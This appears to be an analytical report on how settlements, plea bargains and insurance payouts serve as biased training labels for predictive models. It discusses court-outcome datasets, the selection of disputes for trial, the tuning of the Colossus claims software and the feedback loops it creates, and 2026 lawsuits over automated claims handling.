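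In statistics, a quantity is identified if unlimited data of the available kind would narrow it down to one value. Settlements alone do not identify the merit of a claim, since weak bargaining and a weak claim can produce the same figure. Suppose a second insurer's claimants without lawyers bargain as well as anyone but have weaker claims. Its files could contain the same numbers as the first insurer's, and any training method would then produce the same model from both. Someone has to choose between the two explanations on other grounds. In their bail study, Steging and Zbiegień found that assumptions about unknowable labels could affect the results at least as much as the choice of model.

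An outside measure of merit would help. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines official records of disaster losses, which depend partly on how well each county collects data. Sensor readings depend on the disaster but not on the county's data collection. (The paper calls these readings "proxies", but they are meant to be free of the bias, whereas the postcode carried it.) The method uses the outside measure to find cases of similar severity, then compares recorded losses between those that seem to have the bias and those that do not.

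For injury claims, the outside measure might be a grade from surgeons who knew neither the settlement nor whether the claimant had a lawyer. If claimants with lawyers settled for $9,000 more than claimants without them at the same grade, the difference would probably come from representation, not the injury. This holds only if the grade is independent of bargaining power. If lawyers send clients to doctors who write more alarming reports, and the surgeons rely on those reports, the comparison will understate the effect of representation. The method also assumes that some recorded cases are free of bias. In the example, even claimants with lawyers settle $5,000 below the average award, and comparing the two groups would not reveal a shortfall they share.

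Several imperfect measures can sometimes replace one good one. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) assumes that the measures' errors are independent given the true label, and estimates each measure's error rates from how the measures agree and disagree. Suppose this shows that a rater flags 90 percent of offensive comments and 20 percent of harmless ones. If the rater flags 48 percent of all comments, the true share of offensive ones is (0.48 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 40 percent. An insurer's valuation and the final settlement would be risky to use as two such measures, because both might be lower for a claimant without a lawyer, and the method would then treat their shared error as part of the true value.

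The other option is a change in bargaining power that has nothing to do with merit. For example, a charity might offer free lawyers by lottery. Winners and losers would have equally strong claims on average, so a difference in their average settlements must come from the lawyers. If the lottery shows that a lawyer adds $9,000, but represented claimants in the ordinary files settle for $15,000 more than unrepresented ones, the remaining $6,000 probably reflects differences in the claims or the claimants. The lottery could not isolate the bargaining weight, because a lawyer may also improve the claimant's chance of winning in court, and it would not show what a court would have awarded.

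### All the labels or only the majority

When several raters have judged the same item, the dataset's makers can avoid some of these problems by keeping every answer. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2026; first posted in 2022) analyzes what dataset makers lose by publishing only the majority vote. In its basic model, each rater answers yes or no, and the chance of a "yes" rises along an S-shaped curve as a weighted sum of the item's features increases. The paper compares fitting this curve to all the labels with fitting it to the majority votes.

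Both methods learn which features count towards a "yes", but only the first learns the right probabilities. The second learns how likely a majority is to say "yes". If each rater has a 60 percent chance of saying "no", a majority of five will say "no" 68 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 will do so 98 percent of the time. Hiring more raters therefore makes the model more overconfident. In the theory, the weights grow roughly with the square root of the number of raters. Someone who has only the majority votes, and does not know how many raters there were or the shape of the curve, cannot correct the overconfidence, because many different sets of probabilities would produce the same votes.

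Majority votes also waste information. With four times as many raters, the variance of the learned direction (the relative weights of the features) falls to about a quarter if the model uses every label, but only to about half if it uses majority votes. The votes are informative mainly for items on which raters are almost evenly split, and such items become rarer as the panel grows. The advantage of using every label is largest when most items are easy and nearly disappears when raters are almost evenly split on most items.

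However, these gains depend on the assumed curve being right. If it is wrong, perhaps because some raters are much more reliable than others, the method that uses all the labels eventually stops improving as raters are added. The majority-vote method keeps improving at its slower rate, so it is the more robust choice when nobody can model the raters well. Cheng and colleagues show that estimating each rater's reliability first, while keeping all the labels, can restore the faster rate.

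Their experiments mostly favour full labels. On 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, each with 39 labels, the full-label model made fewer errors and gave more accurate probabilities. On 10,000 everyday images with about 50 labels each, the two methods hardly differed, because raters were unanimous on more than 80 percent of the images. The full-label model did better on the 441 images where agreement was 90 percent or less. It also did better in a larger test with simulated raters, but the researchers had generated those labels from the same kind of model they were fitting.

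The theory assumes that all raters apply the same underlying rule, with different amounts of noise. Two camps of raters with opposite views of political satire would violate that assumption, so the theory's finding that majority votes are robust is no reason to think that majority votes treat such a dispute fairly. Settlement files have a more basic problem, since they often omit the demands and offers that would correspond to individual labels.

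### Splitting disagreement into components

*From Ground Truth to Measurement*, the 2026 paper behind the diagnostic mentioned earlier, tries to separate the reasons labels vary. It writes a label as f(μ + δ, β, ρ, σ). When raters judge whether a comment is offensive, μ is the reading they share, and δ is how far one rater consistently departs from it. β is the difficulty of the comment, ρ is a rater's habits across all comments, such as missing sarcasm, and σ is the effect of temporary conditions like tiredness. In the terms used earlier, ρ and σ are label noise, and δ is real disagreement.

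The paper tested this on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from the other and explained their answers. Two months later, they judged the pooled answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. If there is one truth and some items are hard, most of the variation in these judgments should come from the items. The estimated variance was 0.94 for items, 1.16 for judges, 0.23 for particular pairings of annotator and judge, and 0.02 for the annotators who wrote the answers. The paper concludes that individual truths describe this task better than a single shared one.

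The numbers don't seem to fully support that conclusion. Items mattered almost as much as judges, four people is a very small sample for estimating how judges vary, and high variance among judges could simply mean that some were stricter than others. The pairings are better evidence of different interpretations, but as the paper acknowledges, two people may agree because they had the same training or use the same shortcut.

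An insurer could run a similar study by asking several adjusters to value the same claims twice. This would show which adjusters are generous and which claims are hard to value, but not a bias that all the adjusters share. If they all marked down claims from people without lawyers by the same amount, the analysis would treat the lower value as a property of the claim.

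## Court records in which a win can mean a settlement

### A dataset that counts settlements as wins

Insurance files record the amount of a settlement, but court records often show only that a case settled. Anyone training a model to predict who wins must therefore decide how to label settled cases. *ClassActionPrediction* (Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues, 2022) counts them as wins for the plaintiff. Its dataset covers about 10,800 American class actions from 2012 to 2022. In a class action, one person sues on behalf of everyone harmed by the same conduct. Each example pairs text from the complaint that opened the lawsuit with the label "win" or "lose".

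| Recorded outcome | Label | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | win | 5,234 | 48.6% |
| Other outcome for the plaintiff | win | 58 | 0.5% |
| Uncontested dismissal | lose | 4,544 | 42.2% |
| Dismissal on the defendant's motion | lose | 755 | 7.0% |
| Other outcome for the defendant | lose | 170 | 1.6% |

Settlements make up about 99 percent of the wins, so the training data contain almost no examples of a plaintiff winning in court. A model trained on these labels mainly learns to distinguish complaints that led to a recorded settlement from those that led to a dismissal.

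There is a case for coding settlements as wins. Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker (2024), in *Settlement as Construct*, quote two earlier scholars who called settlement "the most common successful outcome for plaintiffs". Verdicts in class actions are also too rare to train on. The Institute for Legal Reform, a business group that campaigns to limit such lawsuits, published a study of 148 federal class actions filed in 2009, and none had gone to trial by September 2013. The Global Legal Post's *Vast majority of US class action cases never go to trial* reports that 1,788 class actions settled and 109 went to trial between 2023 and 2025.

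But a settlement can be anything from full compensation to a small payment to end the lawsuit. If the plaintiff in the $100,000 bargaining example had only a 25 percent chance of winning, the case would settle for $20,000, assuming the same trial costs and equal bargaining power. Under this coding, that settlement counts as a win, although a court would rule for the defendant three times out of four.

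Semo and colleagues tested a Longformer, a language model built for long documents, on 200 randomly chosen cases. It gave the right label in 63 percent of them. Human experts, who were final-year law students and employees of the legal technology company behind the dataset, were right in 53 percent. Answering "lose" every time would score about 51 percent on the full dataset, and with only 200 cases the experts' result is hard to distinguish from guessing. The experts scored 60 percent and the model 67 percent on the cases where the experts felt confident.

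Semo and colleagues describe the task as estimating how the court will decide. In about nine out of ten cases, though, the recorded outcome is a settlement or an uncontested dismissal, so there was no contested decision to predict. An expert who correctly judged a claim to be weak and answered "lose" would get no credit if the defendant paid a little to end the case. The 63 percent is a fair measure of how well the model predicts these labels, but it is weak evidence of how well the model judges legal claims.

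The model may not need to weigh the merits of a claim to predict its outcome. In one complaint about unpaid overtime, the word that most influenced a related model was "flsa", the acronym of the federal law on wages and hours. The researchers took the model's attention to this word, along with "work" and "wages", as a possible sign of limited understanding. They also found that some areas of law were strongly correlated with one label, which suggests a simpler explanation. If wage claims usually settle and another kind of claim usually ends in dismissal, a model can do better than chance by identifying the kind of claim.

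### Settlements hidden among dismissals

Uncontested dismissals make up 83 percent of the cases labeled "lose", and some of them are probably settlements. A plaintiff who has accepted a private payment can file the same notice of voluntary dismissal as one who has run out of money or lost interest, and the notice need not mention the payment. Alexander and colleagues call such notices an inconclusive signal, and point out that some courts expect a voluntary dismissal after the parties report a settlement.

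Class actions give the parties a further reason to settle and drop a case, because the person who brought the lawsuit can settle individually and leave the rest of the class with nothing. In Insurance Journal's *Study* (2007), 12 percent of the class actions against insurers ended in a settlement for the whole class and another 20 percent in individual settlements. Lee, Willging and colleagues (2008), in *Impact of the Class Action Fairness Act on the Federal Courts*, studied class actions that reached federal court because the parties were from different states. Plaintiffs voluntarily dismissed most of the cases that stayed there. The Institute for Legal Reform's study counted voluntary dismissals and individual settlements together, at 30 percent of its cases, so its figures cannot separate the two either.

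None of this shows how many of the 4,544 uncontested dismissals involved a payment. If a quarter of them did, 1,136 labels would change from "lose" to "win", and the share of wins would rise from 49 to 60 percent. Under the current labels, a model that correctly predicted a payment in those cases would be scored as wrong.

Counting settlements is difficult in ordinary lawsuits too. People often say that 95 percent of civil cases settle, a figure that comes from subtracting trials from filings and calling everything else a settlement. Alexander and colleagues examined 346,916 federal civil cases filed in 2016 and 2017. They trained a language model to classify the entries in each docket sheet, the court's running list of events in a case. The settlement rate they found depends on the definition:

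- About 30 percent of cases contained an explicit sign of agreement, such as a joint motion to dismiss.
- The figure rose to 57 percent when they included voluntary dismissals with no such sign.
- It reached 63 percent, in a slightly smaller set of cases, when they added cases that only the federal courts' official database marked as resolved by the parties.

The official database missed almost 40,000 cases that the docket sheets suggested the parties had resolved. It has no public definition of "settled", so court clerks may use different codes for the same event. It also usually allows only one outcome code per case, which hides partial settlements. If a patient settles with a hospital and then loses at trial against the surgeon, neither "win" nor "lose" describes the case. About 12 percent of the cases had more than one such outcome, and 84 percent of those included a settlement or voluntary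 dismissal.

These errors are probably not random. Alexander and colleagues suggest that a defendant may want to keep the word "settlement" off the record because it hints that the defendant is liable or wealthy. A company facing hundreds of similar claims has more reason to worry about this than a defendant facing one. If such companies hide more of their settlements, a model trained on the records would learn that plaintiffs rarely succeed against them, even where the companies often pay.

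### Which disputes reach a judgment

Dropping the settled cases and training only on judgments would avoid these problems but leave an unusual set of cases, for reasons George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained in 1984 in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. They start by placing the facts of each dispute on a line. In a car accident, the line might measure how carelessly the driver behaved. The law sets a point on this line, and the plaintiff wins if the driver's carelessness reaches it. Both sides know the legal standard, but each estimates the driver's conduct with some error.

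Each side then turns its estimate into a chance that the plaintiff will win. The same disagreement about the facts makes these chances differ far more in a close case. In an example from Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, the defendant's estimate is one standard deviation below the plaintiff's. If the plaintiff's estimate falls exactly on the legal standard, the plaintiff sees a 50 percent chance of winning and the defendant sees 16 percent, a gap of 34 points. If the plaintiff's estimate is two standard deviations below the standard, the plaintiff sees a 2.2 percent chance and the defendant sees 0.1 percent, a gap of about 2 points.

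In this model, a case goes to trial when the gap is larger than the savings from settling, measured as a share of the amount at stake. The parties in the bargaining example would save $30,000 on a $100,000 claim, so their threshold is 30 points. The close case goes to trial and the very weak one settles. Trials therefore come mainly from disputes near the legal standard. As both sides' estimates become more accurate, only the closest disputes go to trial, split about evenly between the two sides of the standard. Plaintiffs' win rate at trial then approaches 50 percent, wherever the standard lies, as long as both sides have the same amount at stake.

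Klerman and Lee's 2025 review concludes that the general point still holds and tried cases are not a random sample of disputes, but nearly all studies find a win rate other than the predicted 50 percent. A better estimate of the American settlement rate is about two-thirds, and in other countries the rate is often 20 percent or lower. Priest and Klein had inferred a settlement rate of 99 percent, which would mean that the parties predict outcomes very accurately. They based it on a trial rate of 1 percent, but judges decide many cases without a trial.

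Success rates at trial seem to carry some information about the quality of the underlying claims, although Priest and Klein thought they could carry none. One study started from the premise that workers bring weaker discrimination claims in recessions, when new jobs are harder to find, and it found that plaintiffs then won a smaller share of trials. Even so, a model trained on judgments will not represent the wider pool of disputes.

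Selection is hard to correct for because it doesn't always work in the same direction. In one study of medical malpractice, experts reviewed the files of both settled and tried claims. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10 percent went to trial, compared with 23 percent of the others, so the stronger claims were more likely to settle. Klerman found the opposite in private criminal prosecutions from the thirteenth century. Judges had begun to take jury verdicts even in cases the parties had already settled, probably to the parties' surprise. Juries found 37 percent of the defendants guilty in the settled cases and 82 percent in the others. A third study, of New York City cases, found almost no difference between the average settlement and the average value of going to trial.

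The medieval cases differ greatly from a modern class action, but they are a rare example of settlements for which someone later supplied the missing verdicts. Coding those settlements as wins for the prosecutor would have mislabeled 63 percent of them.

### Filling in decisions that no court made

Developers today have no such verdicts and must assume what the court would have decided. In 2025, Steging and Zbiegień used cases from the European Court of Human Rights to test how much the choice of assumption matters. A Chamber of seven judges hears most of the court's cases. A few go on to the Grand Chamber, which has 17 judges and whose decision is final. They chose the Grand Chamber's decision as their target, so the label of a case that only a Chamber had decided was indeterminate. The missing label is the result of a further review, not of a trial that a settlement prevented, but the problem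 for a developer is similar.

All the cases concerned the right to a fair trial, and the model had to predict from the court's account of the facts whether a violation had occurred. Steging and Zbiegień compared nine ways of handling the Chamber cases, much as the cardiac-arrest study did with its patients. They applied each method to seven training sets with equal numbers of violations and non-violations, producing 63 training sets in all. The table shows the average score and its standard deviation across the seven sets. Scores are correlations multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

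| Treatment of Chamber cases in training | Score on Chamber cases | Score on Grand Chamber cases |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the Chamber's decision (the default) | 14.4 ± 2.6 | −4.7 ± 6.1 |
| Leave them out | 0.1 ± 3.0 | 18.7 ± 20.0 |
| Leave them out, and give more weight to Grand Chamber cases that resemble them | 1.2 ± 6.8 | 23.1 ± 17.4 |
| Copy the result of the most similar Grand Chamber case | 9.1 ± 6.6 | 5.5 ± 11.0 |
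| Use each judge's vote as a separate label | 16.2 ± 4.4 | −5.9 ± 14.7 |
| Use the average vote | 14.5 ± 3.9 | 1.9 ± 17.3 |
| Record a violation if any judge found one | 11.6 ± 5.5 | 1.4 ± 19.2 |
| Record no violation if any judge found none | 14.4 ± 3.1 | 3.9 ± 16.6 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | 15.2 ± 3.7 | 1.3 ± 13.4 |

The default method, which most research on predicting judgments uses, did about as well as any on Chamber cases and no better than chance on Grand Chamber cases. The two methods that left out the Chamber cases had the reverse result. A developer who tested the default method only on Chamber cases, which are far more plentiful, would have seen nothing wrong.

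These scores are not a reliable way to rank the methods. The Grand Chamber test set has only 34 cases, so random guessing would often score 17 points above or below zero. The scores also vary widely between training sets, and the two methods that look best had 116 training cases per set, compared with 1,376 Chamber cases for the default. The paper states that it is not trying to find the best method.

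Their other result is firmer because it does not depend on knowing the right answers. For one fairly ordinary Chamber case, the average prediction of a violation ranged from 0.02 to 0.93 depending on the method. The researchers looked for an explanation in the case and found no clear one.

### Settlement as an outcome of its own

A simpler solution is to label settlements as a separate outcome. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. They used 102,721 civil cases from federal and state courts in 12 states, with 835,190 filings and orders. The model made a new forecast at each filing, using only what was already on the record, and the researchers tested it on cases later than those in its training data.

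The model was right in 61 percent of forecasts, while always predicting a settlement would have been right in 45 percent. Forecasts that gave a win or a loss a probability above 90 percent were correct at least 95 percent of the time, but only about one filing in twenty produced such a forecast. The best predictor was how often plaintiffs had won in similar earlier cases.

Settlement was most common in cases of intermediate predictability. About a quarter of the filings with the clearest forecasts came from cases that settled, compared with more than half of the filings with low to intermediate uncertainty and about a third of those with the highest. The researchers suggest that clear cases often end without bargaining because the defendant never responds or the judge dismisses a weak claim. In the most uncertain cases, the two sides may disagree too much to settle, as Priest and Klein argued.

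Lera and colleagues acknowledge that part of this pattern follows from how the study measures uncertainty. A forecast is most uncertain when it gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third. If the forecasts are roughly accurate, about a third of cases with such forecasts will settle, whatever the parties are thinking. Nearly all the very confident forecasts are of wins or losses, so few of those cases can be settlements. A measure based only on the odds of winning against losing would better test the bargaining explanation.

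A separate category for settlements also misses those that don't appear in the court record. In the sample, 34 percent of cases count as settlements, about half the rate that an earlier study estimated for two federal districts. When the parties settled privately and the docket shows only a dismissal, the researchers had to code the case as a loss for the plaintiff. These labels affect the test scores as well as the training. When the model predicted a settlement, the label agreed 57 percent of the time, but some of the apparent mistakes may be cases in which the defendant did pay.

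Still, three outcomes are better than two, because users won't mistake a predicted settlement for a prediction that the plaintiff would win in court. But the label doesn't include the amount the defendant paid, so a generous settlement and a token one get the same label.

### Plea bargains as labels

In a plea bargain, a defendant admits guilt in return for a concession, such as a less serious charge. The Equal Justice Initiative's *Research Finds Evidence of Racial Bias in Plea Deals* (2017) notes that the overwhelming majority of American criminal cases end this way, and that the deal determines which crime the defendant is convicted of. A model trained on convictions therefore learns mostly from negotiated labels.

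A label taken from a plea bargain can differ from the verdict a trial would have reached. Suppose a defendant has a 30 percent chance of conviction at trial and would be sentenced to 36 months if convicted. The expected sentence is 10.8 months. If the prosecutor offers 6 months for a guilty plea, a defendant who cares only about expected time in prison should accept. The court will then record the defendant as guilty, although a jury would probably have acquitted. A defendant jailed while awaiting trial has even more reason to take the deal.

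The terms may also depend on the defendant's race. Berdejó (2018) compared prosecutors' initial charges in Wisconsin with the final outcomes. According to a Defender Services Office summary (2017), white defendants were 25 percent more likely than Black defendants to have their initial charges dropped or reduced. The gap was larger for minor offences. The Marshall Project's *When Race Tips the Scales in Plea Bargaining* (2017) reports a gap of more than 74 percent on one measure of leniency in misdemeanour cases.

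A model trained on these outcomes would learn the gap. With race deleted from the inputs, it would still learn the gap from proxy variables such as postcode, as in the settlement example.

Berdejó found similar outcomes for Black and white defendants in severe felony cases and among defendants with prior convictions. The gaps appeared in cases where the prosecutor had little information, so Berdejó suggested that race was "perhaps" serving as a proxy for the likelihood of reoffending. This is plausible, but the records cannot prove it, because the strength of the evidence or the quality of the defence might also have differed between the groups in ways the data did not capture. If police were more likely to let white suspects off with a warning, the white defendants who did face charges would have had more serious cases on average, and the true gap would be larger than the measured one.

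The evidence is also local and fairly old. Oliver (2017) notes in *Racial Disparities in Plea Bargaining in Dane County 2000-2006* that Berdejó's data come from a single county. Gilna, in *Study's Data Show Racial Disparity in Plea Bargaining Outcomes*, describes a separate study of 907 felony cases in one Florida county, all with public defenders. The study found that Black defendants were less likely to plead guilty and could expect less in return if they did. Practices probably vary a good deal between places, since prosecutors have so much freedom. *Exploring Plea Negotiation Processes and Outcomes*, a study of Milwaukee and St. Louis Counties from 2021 and 2022, found "a substantial amount of discretion" in how lawyers there negotiate pleas.

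The equal treatment of defendants with prior convictions may be less reassuring than it looks, because many of those convictions came from earlier bargains. If a prosecutor drops the charges against one 19-year-old but not against another who did the same thing, only the second has a criminal record at 25. A prosecutor who then treats people with the same record alike, or a model that uses prior convictions as an input, carries the result of the first bargain into the next case.

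## Insurance payouts as training data

Settlements in insurance files can also reflect earlier bargains, because insurers use past settlements to value new claims. The best documented example is Colossus, a program that recommends amounts for pain and suffering. An Australian government insurer that was losing money commissioned it in 1988 to reduce payments. By about 2010, nearly a quarter of the 100 largest American insurers used it, according to CLM, an association of claims professionals.

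*Low Ball* (Romano and Hunter, 2012) describes in detail how Colossus works. Romano and Hunter wrote it for the Consumer Federation of America, which campaigns for policyholders, so they were not neutral. But Romano had been the insurer Allstate's chief expert on the program, and much of their evidence comes from documents that insurers and software vendors produced in a lawsuit.

### From an injury to a stored payment

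Suppose a driver injures their neck in a crash and claims against the other driver's insurer. An adjuster, the employee who handles the claim, reads the medical records and chooses from about 600 injury codes. The adjuster also enters the treatments, any permanent impairment and a prognosis. Each code has a number of severity points, and the insurer sets a dollar value per point for each region. If the codes add up to 500 points and a point is worth $20 locally, the top of the recommended range is $10,000. The bottom is usually 20 percent lower, here $8,000.

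The adjuster offers $8,000, the driver asks for $15,000, and they settle on $9,000 for pain and suffering, plus medical bills and lost wages. The insurer closes the file and stores the payment with the claim's codes.

If a model is later trained on the claim file, the insurer will have chosen the model's inputs as well as negotiated its label. Romano and Hunter give the example of a patient whose doctors diagnose a herniated disc. If the scan report does not mention pressure on the spine, the adjuster may enter a soft-tissue injury instead, and Colossus will recommend a much smaller payment. The stored record then pairs a minor injury with a small payment. An auditor who compared payments with codes would find nothing wrong, and the herniated disc would be missing from the model's training data.

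### Fitting the software to past settlements

Colossus applies fixed rules and does not learn from examples by itself, but a process called tuning has a similar effect. Experienced adjusters first agree on the value of each claim in an invented set, and these figures determine Colossus's starting values. The insurer then enters a sample of settled claims and compares the recommendations with what it paid. Some insurers repeat this comparison every year, and others do so less often.

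The main measure is the payment rate, which is the settlement divided by the top of the recommended range. The neck injury claim settled for $9,000 and the top of its range was $10,000, so its rate is 0.9. The goal of retuning is normally a rate of 1.00, so if claims across the region settled like this one, the insurer would cut the value of a point from $20 to $18.

An insurer can also decide in advance how much it wants to save. If it sets the values so that past settlements are 1.25 times the top of the range, the top is 80 percent of what it used to pay (1 / 1.25). One Allstate memo from the lawsuit describes tuning Colossus "about 20% less" than the average in the company's regions. The vendor, Computer Sciences Corporation, advertised average savings of 19.8 percent.

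These savings show that an insurer could change its future labels by changing a setting. Insurers may not have underpaid anyone, because the earlier payments could have been too generous.

### What regulators found at Allstate

In 2009, state insurance regulators began an 18-month examination of Allstate's use of Colossus. CLM reports that the regulators received data on nearly 2 million injury claims and reviewed more than a million pages of documents. They found that Allstate had tuned the program inconsistently across its regions. Steven Nachman, a New York regulator, told CLM that regional managers had too much discretion and that some had left out important data such as jury verdicts.

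New York's insurance superintendent said that "we found no systemic underpayment of bodily injury claims", Claims Journal reported. In 2010 Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to 45 states, which were to spend it on training examiners. It also agreed to use a uniform method to choose the claims for tuning Colossus, to tell claimants that it might use the program, and not to require adjusters to settle solely on the program's recommendation.

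The agreement was itself a compromise, in which Allstate neither admitted nor denied fault, so it is weak evidence about what the company did. The regulators' finding is stronger evidence because they had so many claims to examine, but payment records alone cannot show what the claims were worth. Romano and Hunter also complain that the examiners never interviewed Romano.

### Which claims stay in the sample

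Before retuning, insurers remove claims that might distort the result, a step known as scrubbing. Romano and Hunter allege that some insurers scrub jury verdicts and other expensive claims to lower future offers. Suppose nine similar claims settle for $10,000 each and a jury awards $40,000 for a tenth. Removing the verdict lowers the average from $13,000 to $10,000.

Romano and Hunter consider verdicts the best measure of what a claim is worth. That seems too strong, because the court records showed that tried cases are an unusual sample. But verdicts are the only payments in the data that the insurer did not agree to, so removing them would leave only negotiated amounts.

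Insurers may exclude settlements more than 50 percent above or below the Colossus recommendation. This can lower the average even though the rule looks neutral, because a few injury payments are very large and the rule probably removes more money from the top than from the bottom. The rule also relies on the program's own recommendations to decide which settlements can be used to correct them.

Allstate's agreement with the regulators allows the exclusion of some low and high payments. Excluding payments no larger than the claimant's bills and lost wages removes some low settlements. The agreement also excludes payments that reach the policy limit, which makes sense because a payment of $25,000 under a $25,000 policy could reflect an injury worth that much or ten times as much. But this also removes many of the worst injuries, so the net effect of the two exclusions on the average is hard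 to predict.

The industry's main reply is that the software makes payments consistent. A vice president of Computer Sciences Corporation told CLM that Colossus helps reduce subjectivity in evaluating claims. This is a benefit if two people with the same whiplash injury would otherwise receive different amounts because they had different adjusters. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the regulators' association, told Insurance Journal that it expected such programs to be only one factor in a settlement.

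A program can be consistent and still undervalue every claim by 20 percent. Some people at the vendor seem to have doubted that consistency was what customers wanted. An internal guide advised consultants to replace "savings" with a vaguer word such as "consistency", and an employee wrote in 2005 that clients had not spent millions "just to get consistent".

### A loop that feeds on its own payments

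Repeated tuning creates a feedback loop because the program influences the settlements later used to tune it. Suppose adjusters treat the top of the range as a ceiling, and their average payment falls to 95 percent of its previous level after each retuning. An injury that once brought $20,000 would bring $19,000 after one round and about $11,975 after ten, or 60 percent of the original amount. Allstate's agreement calls for retuning every 12 to 18 months, so ten rounds would take 10 to 15 years. The payment rate would be 0.95 in every round, close to the target of 1.00.

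Claimants can limit the fall by going to court. In the earlier $100,000 example, the plaintiff should refuse anything below $40,000. If settlements began at $55,000 and fell by 5 percent a round, they would drop below that minimum in the seventh round. Some claimants would then sue, and their awards could raise the program's values. If the insurer removed those awards from the sample, it would contain only the claimants who had accepted the lower amounts.

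An outside valuation would also limit the fall. Suppose each retuning weighted recent payments at 80 percent and an independent estimate of $20,000 at 20 percent. If adjusters still paid 95 percent of the program's value V, then V would settle at about $16,700, the solution to V = 0.8 × 0.95V + 0.2 × 20,000. The loop can also raise payments. If each round paid 105 percent of the last, payments would rise by 63 percent over ten rounds.

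Some evidence suggests that adjusters resist a downward loop. In a sales paper for a rival program, the Insurance Services Office put the initial savings from Colossus at about 20 percent but later savings mostly at 1 to 7 percent. It attributed the drop to adjusters learning how to answer the program's questions to get the amount they needed to settle. The figures may be unreliable given their source, but the behaviour is plausible. It would also corrupt the data in a new way, by pairing realistic payments with exaggerated injuries. The Office said its own program would record repeated attempts to get a higher number and alert the adjuster's supervisor.

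### When the law changes but the injuries do not

Changes in the law on insurers' "bad faith" provide a natural experiment on what payments measure. The studies concern uninsured motorist cover, which lets drivers claim from their own insurer after an accident caused by an uninsured driver. Traditionally, an insurer that wrongly refused to pay such a claim risked little more than the amount it already owed. In 1973, California's supreme court allowed policyholders to sue over such refusals as a tort, a civil wrong for which courts can award punitive damages and damages for distress. Courts in 27 states had followed by 1997.

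*Does the Threat of Insurer Liability for “Bad Faith” Affect Insurance Settlements?* (Asmat and Tennyson, 2014) studied claims from accidents in 42 states between 1972 and 1997. States adopted liability for bad faith in different years, which helped separate its effect from lasting differences between states. Settlements rose under the rule and insurers were less likely to underpay, with little sign that the effect faded.

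In *First-Party Insurance Bad Faith Liability*, Tennyson and Warfel estimate the difference from a survey of nearly 6,000 claims in 1997. Payments were 12.4 percent higher in states with the tort rule, after adjusting for the accident, the injury and whether the claimant had a lawyer. A claim that would otherwise pay $20,000 would therefore pay about $22,500. The amounts policyholders claimed did not differ significantly.

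Browne, Pryor and Puelz (2004), in *The Effect of Bad-Faith Laws on First-Party Insurance Claims Decisions*, studied 1992 claims from more than 60 insurers and also found higher payments under bad-faith laws. To their surprise, the increase was larger for claimants without lawyers, perhaps because claimants with lawyers could already credibly threaten to sue. In the bargaining formula, the threat of extra damages raises what the insurer would lose at trial, so the settlement can rise even if the bargaining weight stays the same.

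Tennyson and Warfel, writing for the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, argue instead that fear of lawsuits makes insurers examine claims less carefully. Insurers asked for an independent medical examination in 4.1 percent of claims in states with the tort rule, compared with 14.8 percent elsewhere. Paid claims in states with the rule also had more features that the industry associates with fraud. For example, 70 percent involved no visible injury at the scene, compared with 62 percent elsewhere.

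The drop in medical examinations is large and fits this explanation, but it does not show that the extra money went to people who didn't deserve it. The insurer chooses the examining doctor, and genuine whiplash is often invisible at the scene. The comparisons of examinations and warning signs also don't adjust for most other differences between the states. Both accounts could be partly true if the law helped some people with valid claims and some with exaggerated ones.

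Similar claims received different labels under different laws, and for training a model this matters more than the cause. A model trained on payments from before a reform would underestimate payments made after it. The reform may also change which claims settle. *Tort Liability and Settlement Failure* (Asmat and Tennyson, 2016) estimates that the chance of a trial rose by more than 20 percent in the first states to adopt the rule, but by 1997 had fallen to more than 10 percent below the level in states without the rule.

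### Settlement models in 2026

Insurers now use machine learning for the same purpose. Verisk, whose subsidiary sold the rival to Colossus, advertises settlement models in a May 2026 brochure, *Liability Navigator*. The models are built from each insurer's own historical data, and adjusters can use them to prepare their negotiating positions. Verisk refreshes the models every 6 to 12 months, so ten rounds of the feedback loop would take 5 to 10 years. Whether payments drift depends on which claims the insurer includes and whether adjusters keep settling below the recommendations.

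Other models predict events instead of payment amounts. Claims Journal (2014) describes how Zurich used millions of past records to predict which claimants would have surgery or go to court, so that adjusters could act early. Such a model could still reproduce differences in power. If an insurer made better early offers to people who seemed likely to sue, those least able to sue would get the worst offers.

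Claimants' lawyers use AI too, which may make old payments a poor guide to new ones. The average injury payment on personal car policies rose 21 percent in two years, according to Claims Journal's *Bodily Injury Is Now A Big Share of Auto Claims Payouts* (2026). A model trained on payments from two years earlier would predict about 17 percent too little. CCC, which supplied the figures and sells software to insurers, suggests that AI contributed by cutting the time to prepare a demand from days to hours, but its evidence is mainly that the two trends coincided. Claimants' submitted medical expenses rose by about a third in three years, which could explain much of the increase.

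Erik Bahnsen of CCC suggested that patients may be getting steroid injections instead of physical therapy partly because injections lead to higher settlements. If so, an injection is becoming a weaker sign of a serious injury, but a model trained on older claims would still treat it as a strong one.

Several lawsuits challenge automated claims handling. In January 2026, a West Virginia couple sued Liberty Mutual, CCC and other vendors, alleging a scheme to underpay claims. The suit alleges that vendors promised average savings of 15 to 20 percent, much like the old sales pitch for Colossus (Romero, 2026, *Couple sues Liberty Mutual, tech vendors over alleged claims underpayment scheme*). A health insurance case against Cigna over algorithmic denials ended in August 2026, when the court dismissed it a day after the parties filed a joint stipulation (Georgetown Law, *Kisting-Leung et al. v.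 Cigna Corporation et al*).

In a class action against State Farm, Black homeowners allege that the company's screening algorithms subjected their claims to more delay and scrutiny, and in March a judge refused to dismiss the case, as Insurify's *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias* reports. Alston & Bird's *Insurance Insights* (2026), a law firm overview, describes the legal theory in such cases as discrimination through proxy variables, including names, voices and credit scores. If the allegation is true, the delay could also reduce payments to homeowners who cannot wait for the money.

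Regulators are still working out how to examine these systems. In April, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners began testing a tool to assess how insurers manage AI risks, and Ground News' *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias* reports that 12 states are taking part. Examiners of settlement models would need to check how past claims were selected as well as the model itself, because the regulators who examined Allstate found the main problems in the tuning.

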